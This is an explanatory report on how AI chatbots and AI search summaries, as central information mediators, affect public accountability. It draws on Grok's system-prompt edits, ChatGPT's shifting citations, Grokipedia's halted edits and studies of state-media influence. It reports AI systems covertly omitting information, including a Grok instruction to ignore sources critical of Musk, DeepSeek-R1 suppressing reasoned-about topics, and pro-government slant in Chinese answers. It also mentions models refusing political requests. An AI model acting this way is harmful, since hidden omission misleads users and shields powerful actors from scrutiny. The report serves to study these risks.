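# How control over information access by a central AI system affects public accountability

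## What public accountability requires and where an AI system enters

Public accountability means that those who hold power over others must explain their actions to someone who can question them, judge them and impose consequences. A minister answers to a parliament, a hospital to an inspector, and a company to a court. This depends on information, because voters cannot punish a decision they never heard of and a court hears only the cases that people bring to it.

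People used to get most of that information from newspapers and broadcasters, and later from search engines and social media. They now get a growing share of it from AI systems, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT or the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. These systems select some sources, leave others out and word the answer. In this report, an AI mediator is a system of this kind, and a central mediator is one that most of a population depends on while few independent alternatives remain in use. No system today mediates everything a population learns, so the effects of a fully central mediator on accountability must be partly inferred from smaller cases.

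### Accountability as a relationship

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to give a count of what they owned. Citizens now expect the authorities to do the accounting. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word had become a label for good government of any kind, and proposed a narrower meaning that a researcher could check against the facts. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

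Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last element, consequences. Some think explanation and debate are enough. Bovens included consequences because the possibility of a sanction, even if it is never imposed, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He chose the mild word "consequences" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still obtain redress, and because having to explain oneself in front of television cameras is already a penalty.

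Transparency differs from accountability. A water utility that posts all its test results online is transparent, but posting them does not require anyone to read them or question the director. Transparency gives a forum material to work with but does not create the forum. Responsiveness is also different, because it means acting on what people want, usually before or during a decision, whereas accountability concerns what someone has already done. The same utility might poll its customers about water softening and follow the result exactly, yet never answer for a leak.

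Bovens listed five kinds of forum: political ones (voters, parliaments, the media), courts, administrative bodies such as auditors and inspectors, professional associations, and interest groups and the public at large. He doubted whether the last kind always amounts to full accountability, because many of these groups cannot impose consequences. Residents and voters also mostly lack the power to demand documents that courts and inspectors usually have. They have to rely on the information they come across, so they are the first affected when an AI mediator changes how people find it.

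### From a harmful act to a sanction

Suppose a metal-plating plant lets solvent seep into the wells that supply a town, and the water utility keeps pumping from them. A lot has to happen before anyone is held accountable.

Accountability first requires someone to notice a problem, such as a resident who finds that the water smells odd or a doctor who sees the fourth patient in a month with the same complaint. An AI mediator can affect even this step, because the resident may ask a chatbot about the smell before asking a neighbour. If the chatbot attributes the smell to old pipes in the house, the resident may not look into it further, while a suggestion to get a laboratory test helps the resident pursue it. Someone must then record the facts in a dated sample or a medical file, which the mediator has little role in. Next, someone must report the problem to the utility or the health inspector.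 A chatbot can help by naming the right office and drafting the letter, but it can also send the resident to the wrong office.

The readings become public if the inspector posts them or the local paper runs a story. Until then, only a handful of people know about them. The rest of the town still has to find the readings, and the mediator has the most influence at this stage. A resident who asks whether the tap water is safe receives a finished answer, which may or may not include the readings. The resident also has to understand them. If the solvent level is ten millionths of a gram per litre and the legal limit is five, then "a trace amount" and "twice the legal limit" are both accurate, and the mediator's wording determines which the resident reads. Finally, people act by filling a council meeting, suing, or voting the council out. The utility's director has to explain the delay at a hearing,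 and a regulator or court imposes a fine. The accountability relationship Bovens describes begins only at this stage, and all the earlier stages contribute to it.

Jungherr and Schroeder (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the public arena*, describe the wider setting for this as a "public arena", the connected spaces, from news media to digital platforms, where people publish and dispute information about common concerns. The arena lets the public see what elites are doing and lets elites see what the public wants. It also lets people see each other. The water case depends on this, because twelve households with the same rash will each treat it as a private problem until they learn of one another. The next household can read a complaint on a neighbourhood website, but a question typed into a chatbot normally stays between the person who asked and the company that runs the service.

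The chain of accountability does not always need the public. An inspector's routine test can detect the solvent before any resident smells it, and a single reporter can investigate a complaint and publish the story. An AI system that fails to show people the readings therefore does the most harm where nobody tests regularly and no local newspaper is left.

### How an AI mediator makes an answer

Such a system is built around a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. The model learns to do this in training by adjusting to the statistical patterns in a very large body of text. Training stops at some date, so the model does not contain a reading that the inspector posted last week. In further rounds of training, the developer rewards the kinds of answers it wants, which determines much of the model's tone and how cautious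 its answers are.

Jungherr and Schroeder argued that a model that learns from past text is biased towards the average of that text. They expected it to handle a standard news item well, but thought it may lose the details that give a grievance its point when the grievance is expressed in an unusual local or cultural idiom. They reasoned from how models worked in 2023 and did not measure the effect. Models have improved greatly since, and tests are needed to show how much of this bias remains.

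To answer questions about current events, the system needs retrieval, which means looking up outside sources while it writes. It sends one or more queries to a search index, ranks the pages it receives, and composes an answer from the top few. The inspector's readings can drop out at any of these points. The index may not contain them, perhaps because the inspectorate's website blocks automated visitors. They may rank below a reassuring page from the utility. Or the system may read them and leave them out of the answer. Some questions trigger no lookup, and the system then answers from its training alone. Companies can also settle part of the selection in advance by contract. Apple, for example, has agreements with more than 20 news organisations, including the Associated Press, CNN, Newsmax and the BBC, to supply current information for answers by its assistant Siri, according to the Pew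 Research Center's *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results* (2026).

Two further layers come from the operator, the company that offers the service. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's question. It can prescribe a tone, prefer certain sources or put a subject off limits, and users ordinarily do not see it. Refusal rules, which the developer builds in through training or adds as separate filters, block certain answers. Blocking an answer does not necessarily leave the reader worse informed. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) documented that Google switches off its AI summaries for some searches about breaking news and shows original reporting instead. These are still choices about what people read. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*,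 a working draft of March 2026, pointed out that safety filters and similar design choices shape which viewpoints a system expresses, even when every answer is harmless and within policy.

The system may also adjust an answer to the user's location, earlier conversations or personal files. In May 2026 Google extended the use of personal data in its search service to nearly 200 countries, as PPC Land reported in *Google Search gets agents, a new search box and Gemini 3.5* (2026). Personalisation complicates accountability because two neighbours who ask an AI mediator the same question may get different answers, and neither sees the other's. By contrast, everyone who bought the town's newspaper saw the same front page, and anyone could point to what was missing from it.

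### How many people depend on such systems

OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a page that EU law requires the company to keep up to date, reports that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the European Union over the six months to 30 September 2026. If each user is one person, that is around two in five of the EU's roughly 450 million residents, though OpenAI warns against using the figure for anything except legal compliance. The figure was 11.2 million in October 2024 and 41.3 million in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. It had reached 159.1 million by the time the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the strictest class of search service, as TNW reported in *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised*.

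Google reaches even more people. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reported more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and more than a billion for AI Mode, which answers in conversation. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since said the company is merging both with traditional search into one experience. Once that is done, it will be hard to distinguish using Google from using an AI mediator.

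Fewer people use AI chatbots for news than use social media or television. The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveyed about 97,500 people in 48 markets for its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). Ten per cent used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, compared with 54% for social media and video networks and 52% for television. The share using chatbots was 14% in South Korea and 4% in the United Kingdom, and it did not rise in the United States, the UK, France or Germany. Only 1% of all respondents called AI their main source of news. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that a similarly small share of US adults, 8%, used chatbots for that purpose.

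These low figures are good evidence that most people do not yet get their news through AI. They probably understate AI's wider role, because the Reuters Institute counted only standalone chatbots, not the summaries in Google's results. Also, a resident who asks whether a rash could come from the tap water is unlikely to describe that as using AI for news, although a complaint may well begin with that question. Among people who do get news from chatbots, 42% say they always or often click through to the original source. The others are less likely to notice what an answer left out.

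Several companies compete, but three of them took more than nine-tenths of worldwide web traffic to generative AI sites in October 2026. ChatGPT drew 55.7%, Google's Gemini 24.2% and Anthropic's Claude 11.5%, according to figures from the analytics firm Similarweb reported by 林 (2026) in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*. Claude's share was 2.3% a year earlier, so users do move between services. The figures leave out mobile apps and Google's own search pages, which makes Google look smaller than it is.

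Centrality is best treated as a matter of degree. It rises with the share of people who rely on a system and falls with the number of independent alternatives they use. It also varies within a population. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 17% of the youngest adults used chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. For someone who puts every question to one assistant, that assistant is already a central mediator, whatever its market share.

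### Holding others to account, and holding the mediator to account

An AI mediator can enter an accountability relationship as the channel or as the actor, and the two cases need separate treatment.

When the town calls the water utility to account, the utility is the actor, the town is the forum, and the AI system is a channel between them. Accountability depends on whether residents find the inspector's readings, understand them, and learn that others have the same complaint. A poor answer from the AI system makes it harder for the town to hold the utility to account, even if nobody at the AI company has heard of the town.

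When the town asks why the readings were missing from the answer, the actor is the company that operates the mediator. A program cannot owe anyone an explanation or pay a fine, so "holding the mediator to account" means holding its operator to account. The forum might be a regulator, a court, the press or the users themselves. Bovens's "problem of many hands", the difficulty of working out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, also arises here. The readings may be missing because of the firm that runs the search index, the developer that trained the model, the operator that wrote the system prompt, or the inspectorate that blocked automated visitors. With public bodies, courts often avoid the problem by treating the whole organisation as one actor, but that works less well when the contributors are separate companies.

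Outsiders also need a way to examine the system. Jungherr and Schroeder called this assessability, the ability of the public, regulators and professional observers to judge how the structures of the public arena work and what effects they have. Journalism's rule that news and opinion stay apart is a modest example. Newspapers often break the rule, but readers know it and can object. AI mediators have few conventions that users know equally well. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used the term "unauditable authority" for AI systems whose opacity, volume of decisions and barriers to access together overwhelm existing oversight. An AI mediator that gives millions of people private and differing answers presents the same obstacles.

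An accurate mediator does not guarantee an accountable operator, or the reverse. A mediator might report water readings faithfully while its operator answers to nobody, and then nothing prevents a worse version next month. An operator might also pass every inspection while its system keeps missing one small town's readings. The two problems overlap more as a mediator becomes more central, because people would then learn of its faults largely through the mediator itself, and its operator would control part of the evidence against itself.

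## What counts as control over access, and when selection becomes manipulation

Control over access to information is the ability to change what many people find or are told. A company that runs an AI mediator has this ability even if it never uses it, and even if nobody outside the company could tell. In the town with the contaminated wells, the operator of the most popular assistant could add one line to its system prompt, and by the next day no answer about tap water would mention the inspector's readings.

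The number of people affected matters. A librarian who steers one reader away from a book has some influence over that reader, but a ranking rule in a search index affects everyone who searches it.

The operator shares this control with everyone else who contributes to an answer, but not equally. The inspectorate can withdraw only its own pages, whereas the operator can affect answers on any subject.

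### How control differs from censorship, persuasion and error

A state that censors uses law or force to stop people from publishing or reading something. An operator can leave the readings out of its answers, but it can't stop residents who know where to look from opening them on the inspectorate's website. This difference shrinks as a town comes to rely on one mediator, because fewer residents look anywhere else. Governments can also influence what AI systems answer, so an omission may involve both the state and the operator.

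Persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh. If a water utility argues that 10 micrograms of solvent per litre is harmless, residents can compare the figure with the legal limit and disagree. Control over access affects whether they learn of the figure and the limit at all.

Control also does not require false statements. An answer can correctly explain how the utility filters its water and give the right telephone number for complaints, but never mention the solvent. Checking each sentence for errors would not reveal the omission. A false answer, meanwhile, may be an honest mistake, as when a system misreads a table and reports one millionth of a gram instead of ten millionths. Nobody used their control to produce that answer, although the operator is the one who can correct it.

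Deliberate control can have effects that nobody wanted. According to an essay in The Atlantic, excerpted in beSpacific's *the information war will be fought through chatbots*, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis while following an instruction from Google to prioritise diversity. Someone at Google gave that instruction deliberately but presumably did not want those pictures. To judge an omission, we therefore need to know whether somebody made a decision and whether they wanted the result. Three recent episodes show how much outsiders can find out about both.

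### Grok's instructions, February to July 2025

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt that protected Musk: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Several people pointed to the line on X, according to Nolan (2025) in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. They could see it because xAI lets users review the prompt.

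Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that Grok had for a time refused to use such sources. He blamed a former OpenAI employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. He added that the company had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk had played no part. This is the company's own account, and nobody outside could check who had wanted the line, though its purpose was plain to anyone who read it. If the account is right, anyone who could edit the prompt had control over access, and one employee could change what every user learned about the company's owner without a second person's approval.

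In May 2025 Grok spent several hours bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that xAI attributed this to another unauthorised change but did not explain how someone without authority had gained access to the prompt. xAI promised to review any future change before it was made, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publish the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Users could notice this fault without reading the prompt because the remarks about South Africa were so clearly off topic. The February instruction was harder to notice from the answers because it only removed sources.

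xAI changed the prompt again on 7 July 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that the new text told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect views that it could substantiate. The version from two months earlier had only warned it against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media. Users complained that Grok had moved to the right, and one produced an answer that called electing more Democrats "detrimental". Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, put the shift down to the new instructions. The evidence for a shift was a handful of answers, without a count from before and after, and it remains unclear whether Musk ordered the change. But critics had the exact wording in front of them and could argue about it.

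### Reddit's disappearance from ChatGPT's citations

ChatGPT cited the discussion site Reddit far less often in mid-August 2026 than in the preceding weeks, according to Promptwatch, an analytics firm that automatically sends questions to chatbots and records the answers. Reddit supplied an average of 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers from 18 July to 7 August, but only 0.52% from 14 to 17 August, a relative fall of 86%. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) included Promptwatch's warning that a fault in its data collection might explain part of the drop.

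That now looks unlikely. Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026), from a different firm, measured an 88.9% fall in Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations in the week to 16 August. The fall also lasted. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* reported that a third firm, Ahrefs, found Reddit cited in 19.1% of ChatGPT's US answers in March and 2.3% in September. All three firms sell or promote services to companies that want to appear in AI answers, but they used separate samples and all found a decline.

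Only OpenAI knows why ChatGPT began citing Reddit less, so outside explanations differ. On 8 August, the share of ChatGPT's background searches restricted to a single named website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8% in one day, and Reddit's citations began to fall. But the steep drop came six days later, when the share of restricted searches was steady. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* concluded that the change in searching could not account for the whole decline, and noted that OpenAI had not answered a reporter's request for comment.

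Others proposed different explanations. One analyst noticed that Microsoft's Bing had stopped ranking Reddit for ordinary commercial queries, and reasoned that ChatGPT, which supposedly draws on Bing, had lost Reddit results too. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* tested this with a question about selling on an online marketplace. Bing's results page contained no links to Reddit, yet 48 of the 71 pages that ChatGPT fetched for the same question were from Reddit, so Bing cannot be ChatGPT's only source. Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries* suggests that OpenAI may have been steering searches towards particular sites to keep spam out of its answers.

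Nobody can tell from citation counts alone whether changes in ChatGPT's sources reflect a search for better ones or a commercial preference. Among the 200 sites that ChatGPT cites most, publishers with OpenAI licensing agreements received 7.5% of citations in March, 15.8% in July and 12.5% in late September, according to Infobae's *Un análisis revela que ChatGPT cita cada vez menos a Reddit* (2026). But favouritism towards partners does not explain Reddit's fall, because Reddit has such an agreement too. Over the same months, PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, rose from 64th to fourth among the most cited sites, while WebMD, which summarises such research for the public, dropped from 18th to 79th. Many doctors would welcome that change.

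In *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, the programmer Willison (2026) tried to find out whether OpenAI had added an instruction discouraging the use of Reddit. He could not, because OpenAI actively obscures its system prompts and the most thorough collection of leaked prompts he knew of did not yet show a relevant change.

Citation counts also measure influence only loosely. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Often Retrieves But Rarely Cites Reddit Pages, Data Shows* describes an Ahrefs study of 1.4 million prompts to an earlier ChatGPT model. The system often fetched pages from a dedicated Reddit feed but cited only 1.93% of them. Reddit may therefore still affect answers that no longer credit it. That would be a different problem for accountability, because readers would be relying on strangers' posts without knowing it.

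Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations had also dropped suddenly in September 2025, from roughly 10% to about 2%. Some analysts traced that fall to Google, which had just stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once. If they are right, a technical decision at Google changed what OpenAI's chatbot cited, possibly without anyone at either company considering the effect on Reddit. Search Engine Journal's *GPT-5.5 Update Changes How ChatGPT Cites Sources* reported that Reddit's citations in German answers rose by 59% in May 2026, when OpenAI introduced a new model.

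In *Invisible Source Skew*, Klonick and DiResta (2026) coined the title phrase for the way routine product decisions at AI companies gradually shape what people can learn. These decisions concern which sources a system retrieves, which reference works a company keeps up to date and which collections of data it buys. As an example of the last, they cite Google's $10 million bid for the internal records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including some 100 million emails, which could become training material for one developer. No troll farm or forger is involved, and each decision may be sensible on its own. Newspapers and libraries were never neutral either, as Klonick and DiResta conceded, but readers could at least see which institution had made the choice.

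### Grokipedia's halted updates

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that its Grok model writes and edits. Readers can suggest corrections through a form, and the model accepts or rejects them. In the first months, it typically took about three minutes to decide. Around 24 April 2026 the decisions stopped, and xAI made no announcement.

In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) worked out from the outside what had happened. They had noticed that some suggested edits had waited more than six weeks, and first wondered whether the model was avoiding sensitive subjects. To test this, they submitted a harmless fact, that SpaceX had gone public in June, but that suggestion got no response either. They then checked 225,496 suggested edits across 34,519 pages and found no decision from the previous three months,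 with 13,002 suggestions still in the queue. To see whether articles were changing in some other way, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the article text.

A stale encyclopedia matters more when other systems draw on it. In March, before Grokipedia's updates halted, Ahrefs reported roughly 356,000 citations of it in AI answers, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. That count does not cover the halt, but other systems very probably continued to cite Grokipedia during it, since the pages stayed online and looked the same. A person with an error in their Grokipedia biography could find it repeated in ChatGPT, with no working way to correct it at the source.

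Grokipedia was accepting edits again by the end of September, when it also received a new design. The company did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026). The public still does not know whether someone halted the updates on purpose.

Outsiders learned most about Grok, because they could read the instruction itself. For Grokipedia they had a log of edits, which showed when the halt happened and how extensive it was, but not why. For Reddit they had only samples of ChatGPT's answers, so they could estimate the size of the change but had to guess at its cause. How much they learned had little to do with how serious each episode was. If xAI had kept Grok's prompt secret in February 2025, its instruction would have looked much like the Reddit episode to outsiders, who would have seen that certain sources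 were missing and could have thought of several innocent explanations. If OpenAI had published ChatGPT's prompt, Willison could have checked whether OpenAI had told ChatGPT to avoid Reddit, but he would have learned nothing about changes in the search index or in training.

### Two accounts of manipulation

Every answer leaves out nearly everything the system could have included, so selection alone cannot be wrong. But the need to select does not excuse every selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) compares this to a crowded underground train, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another. A man who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes cannot excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable. The entry adds that a person can manipulate others even with accurate information, by choosing which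 facts to present.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that manipulation is wrong because it is concealed. They define it as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting them. Manipulation therefore differs from persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which removes options, because both of those happen in the open. It can take the form of deception, or of arranging true information to exploit a known bias. In an AI answer, the obvious weakness to exploit is that readers cannot see what is missing and tend to take a fluent reply as complete.

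The account fits AI mediators well, but it has trouble with manipulation that the target recognises. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Klenk repeats an example in which a father wants his adult daughter to cancel a trip to New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels guilty enough to stay at home. She knows what he is doing, but most people would still call it manipulation. Susser and colleagues would reply that when people recognise an influence, they can take it into account in their decision. That is true of some guilt trips, but the daughter recognises this one and gives in anyway.

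Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence, whether or not it is hidden. He later dropped the word "careless", as he explained in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because it suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. They are indifferent to whether their influence helps the other person see good reasons. On this view, influence is manipulative if the influencer chose one message over another only because it would work, but not if they chose it because it would help the listener understand the reasons for and against.

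This indifference account classes the father as manipulative, but it may also class too many other people that way. People dress up for a job interview because it makes a good impression, not because a suit is evidence of how they work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses that example against the idea that all non-rational influence is manipulative, and it poses a difficulty for Klenk's account too. A workable definition for public accountability can draw on both sides and treat manipulation as influence on belief or choice that works by being hidden from the person influenced or by bypassing their judgement. The guilt trip counts as manipulation because it bypasses judgement, and the suit does not count so long as the interviewer can discount it.

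Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation damages. Susser and colleagues argued that its deepest harm is the loss of autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions for one's own reasons. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argued that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous, so any claim that manipulation reduced someone's autonomy needs evidence. Accountability does not depend on who is right, because a resident who never hears of the solvent cannot complain about it, even if her autonomy is intact.

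### Four ways to leave out the same fact

Suppose the company behind the town's favourite assistant also owns the metal-plating plant, and the leak has become a local scandal. The assistant's answers do not mention the leak. Whether anyone has manipulated the residents depends on how the omission came about.

The assistant may be openly partisan, with a notice on every screen saying that it speaks for the plating industry, and may argue that solvent limits are too strict. On the hidden-influence account this is advocacy, because residents know whose case they are hearing and can discount it. On Klenk's account the assistant still manipulates if it will use anything that works, but not if it offers considerations that really bear on the question. Even with the notice, a resident who knows that the assistant favours the plant does not know that the inspector found solvent in the wells. Disclosing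 the bias helps only if residents can get information from another source. Grok's July 2025 prompt was open in a weaker sense, since its text was available to read but few people who use a chatbot look for its instructions.

Suppose that the assistant presents itself as neutral and its owner has ordered the staff to keep the scandal out. This is manipulation on both accounts. The owner means to influence what residents believe, hides that aim, and relies on residents being unable to see the omission. The selection isn't meant to help them weigh anything. If the assistant instead replied that it does not answer questions about its owner's businesses, it would still be at fault for suppressing relevant information, but it would not be manipulating residents, because they would know that something was missing and could ask somebody else.

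Grok's February 2025 instruction comes close to this case, with two differences. According to xAI, an employee acted without orders, and the prompt was open to view. Someone who knew about system prompts could have found the line quickly, and several people did, but the influence was effectively secret from users who had never heard of them. Concealment is therefore a matter of degree and depends on what each user knows.

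Third, the operator might hide the readings out of concern for the town. It fears that people will panic, empty the shops of bottled water and block the roads, so it has the assistant give only calm, general advice until the utility can bring in tankers. This is manipulation on the hidden-influence account, and on Klenk's too, because the operator chose the advice for its calming effect. It may still be right. Susser and colleagues add that a greater benefit can sometimes justify the harm of a manipulative act.

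The difficulty is who decides that the benefit was greater. If the operator keeps a record and discloses the omission a few days later, residents and the council can examine the decision and object. If it never does, the operator remains the only judge of its own reasons, and the utility avoids questions about how the solvent got there. An operator can also avoid panic while hiding less. For some breaking news, for example, Google switches off its AI summary and shows original reporting instead, so readers can still get the facts.

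Finally, the omission may be an accident. An engineer tightens a spam filter, and it also discards the inspectorate's website because its pages are old-fashioned and full of repeated tables. Nobody at the company has heard of the town's wells. Susser and colleagues require manipulation to be intentional, so on their account this is not manipulation. Klenk considered whether covert but unintended influence could count, and thought that it did not seem right to say so. The filter is not manipulative by his own test either, since the engineer wanted better sources.

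*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* draws the line between accidental and non-accidental influence, which leaves room for manipulation by systems such as recommender engines even when no person intends it. Web searches cost money, for instance, and Ahrefs found that ChatGPT used one for only 14.4% of its free answers to users who had not logged in. Many of the other questions may not have needed a search. But if a company skipped necessary searches to save money, and a resident missed the readings as a result, the answer would be explained by cost rather than the resident's need to know, even though no one meant to keep the resident ignorant. That might count as manipulation under the indifference account, but it would not under the hidden-influence account.

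Neither account finds manipulation in the spam filter case, but accountability still fails. The assistant's answer may match, word for word, the one the owner ordered. The resident blames old pipes and looks no further, so the utility's director never has to explain why the pumps kept running. The operator does not have to explain anything either, because nobody knows there is something to ask about.

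The accidental filter is in one respect harder to discover than the order, because it leaves a change in the code that nobody connects with water, while an order leaves a message or a line in a prompt and at least one employee who knows of it and might talk. The filter is easier to fix once someone notices it, since no one at the company has a reason to defend it. But an inquiry that looks only for manipulation would find none and might end while the inspectorate's pages were still missing. Bovens's definition of accountability covers both cases, because it requires an actor to explain and justify its conduct whether or not it meant harm, and the operator could have restored the pages in either case.

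## How governments shape what AI systems say

Governments, like the operator of an AI mediator, can change its answers, often without changing the system directly. They can fill the web with text that later becomes training data. Models may refuse to discuss subjects that a government treats as forbidden, or omit them from their answers. Governments can also write rules for AI companies and attach conditions to the contracts they award. In the town with the contaminated wells, this matters most if the state owns the water utility, because the authority that would prefer to forget the readings may then influence the system that residents ask about them.

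### Through training data

The most thorough evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), which reports six linked studies, five of them on China.

The researchers began with two sets of text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of President Xi Jinping. They then looked for long runs of words from these articles in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, contained a match, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, while for football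 and the weather it stayed near the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers tested whether the models had memorized phrases typical of state media. They supplied the first ten words of a 20-word phrase and checked whether the model completed it. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. This text was therefore probably in the models' training data.

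To find out whether such text changes answers, the researchers further trained copies of Llama 2, a Meta model with little Chinese in its original training data. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy.

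This is the only one of the six studies that shows state text causing a change in a model's answers. But Llama 2 is small, and the researchers added the articles after its main training, whereas a commercial developer mixes such articles into a far larger body of text. The experiment shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it is in ChatGPT.

The next two studies examined commercial models by asking the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which were unlabelled and translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. The researchers then used a language model as the judge, and the figure was 84.0% for answers from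 GPT-4o and 88.2% for those from Anthropic's Claude Opus, each higher than for a smaller model from the same company. The pattern held for 822 questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real users had typed into ChatGPT in Chinese.

Only the language of the question varied, so it caused these differences. It is less certain that state media caused them, because Chinese writing may be more favorable to China for other reasons, and developers may put less work into correcting their models in Chinese than in English.

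The last study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press is less free, the models tended to give more pro-government answers in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or a slight one in the opposite direction. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press also differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues argued that state control of the media fits all six results better than any other explanation, though they did not claim that any one study settles the matter. The retraining experiment makes their conclusion reasonable.

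The models in these audits date from 2024 or earlier. Waight and colleagues later repeated the memory test, the comparison of Chinese with English and the 37-country study on the newest models available at publication, and reported that the results held. In one example, ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that it depends on the definition (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to the Associated Press's requests for comment on the research. A developer could close the gap between languages by automatically translating every question into English, but state text would still influence the English answers.

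The researchers found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots. Chinese officials wrote their scripts for newspaper readers. Not all official influence is harmful, either. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies influence models in much the same way, and a parent who asks about vaccines may well want the national schedule. Official influence is a problem for accountability because AI answers don't show where their wording came from. Readers of a party newspaper know who publishes it, but they have no such warning when an American chatbot repeats the same phrases.

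### Through refusals and omissions

A system can also have the relevant facts and leave them out of its answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked the model in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of material that Chinese authorities had suppressed, then compared its reasoning with its final answer. They did the same for 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 Suez Canal blockage.

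The system refused outright, returning an error or a blank, on only 12 topics. On another 72, about 11%, the topic appeared in the system's reasoning but none of its keywords appeared in the final answer. Neither happened with the 20 comparison topics. The problem was most common for topics about the legal system, politics and history.

Qiu and colleagues also gave the written reasoning to a second DeepSeek model to see what answer it would lead to. The real answers on specific events used words such as "oversight", "participation" and "media" less often than the second model's answers did. This is weaker evidence than the 72 answers, because a model that receives a page of reasoning may review it instead of answering the original question. That could explain why neutral words such as "objective" and "dimension" were also missing from the real answers. As for the 72 answers, a keyword count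 can miss an answer that uses other words for the same thing, but that should have affected some of the comparison topics too, and it affected none of them.

American models also refuse political requests. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examined ten models from six companies: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

 The Board is a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions about content, with money that Meta placed in an independent trust.

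In March 2026 the Board's researchers sent each model seven requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Two requests asked for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for texts that justified violence or joked about it. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) do not. The researchers wrote in English from an Australian internet address, repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 answers.

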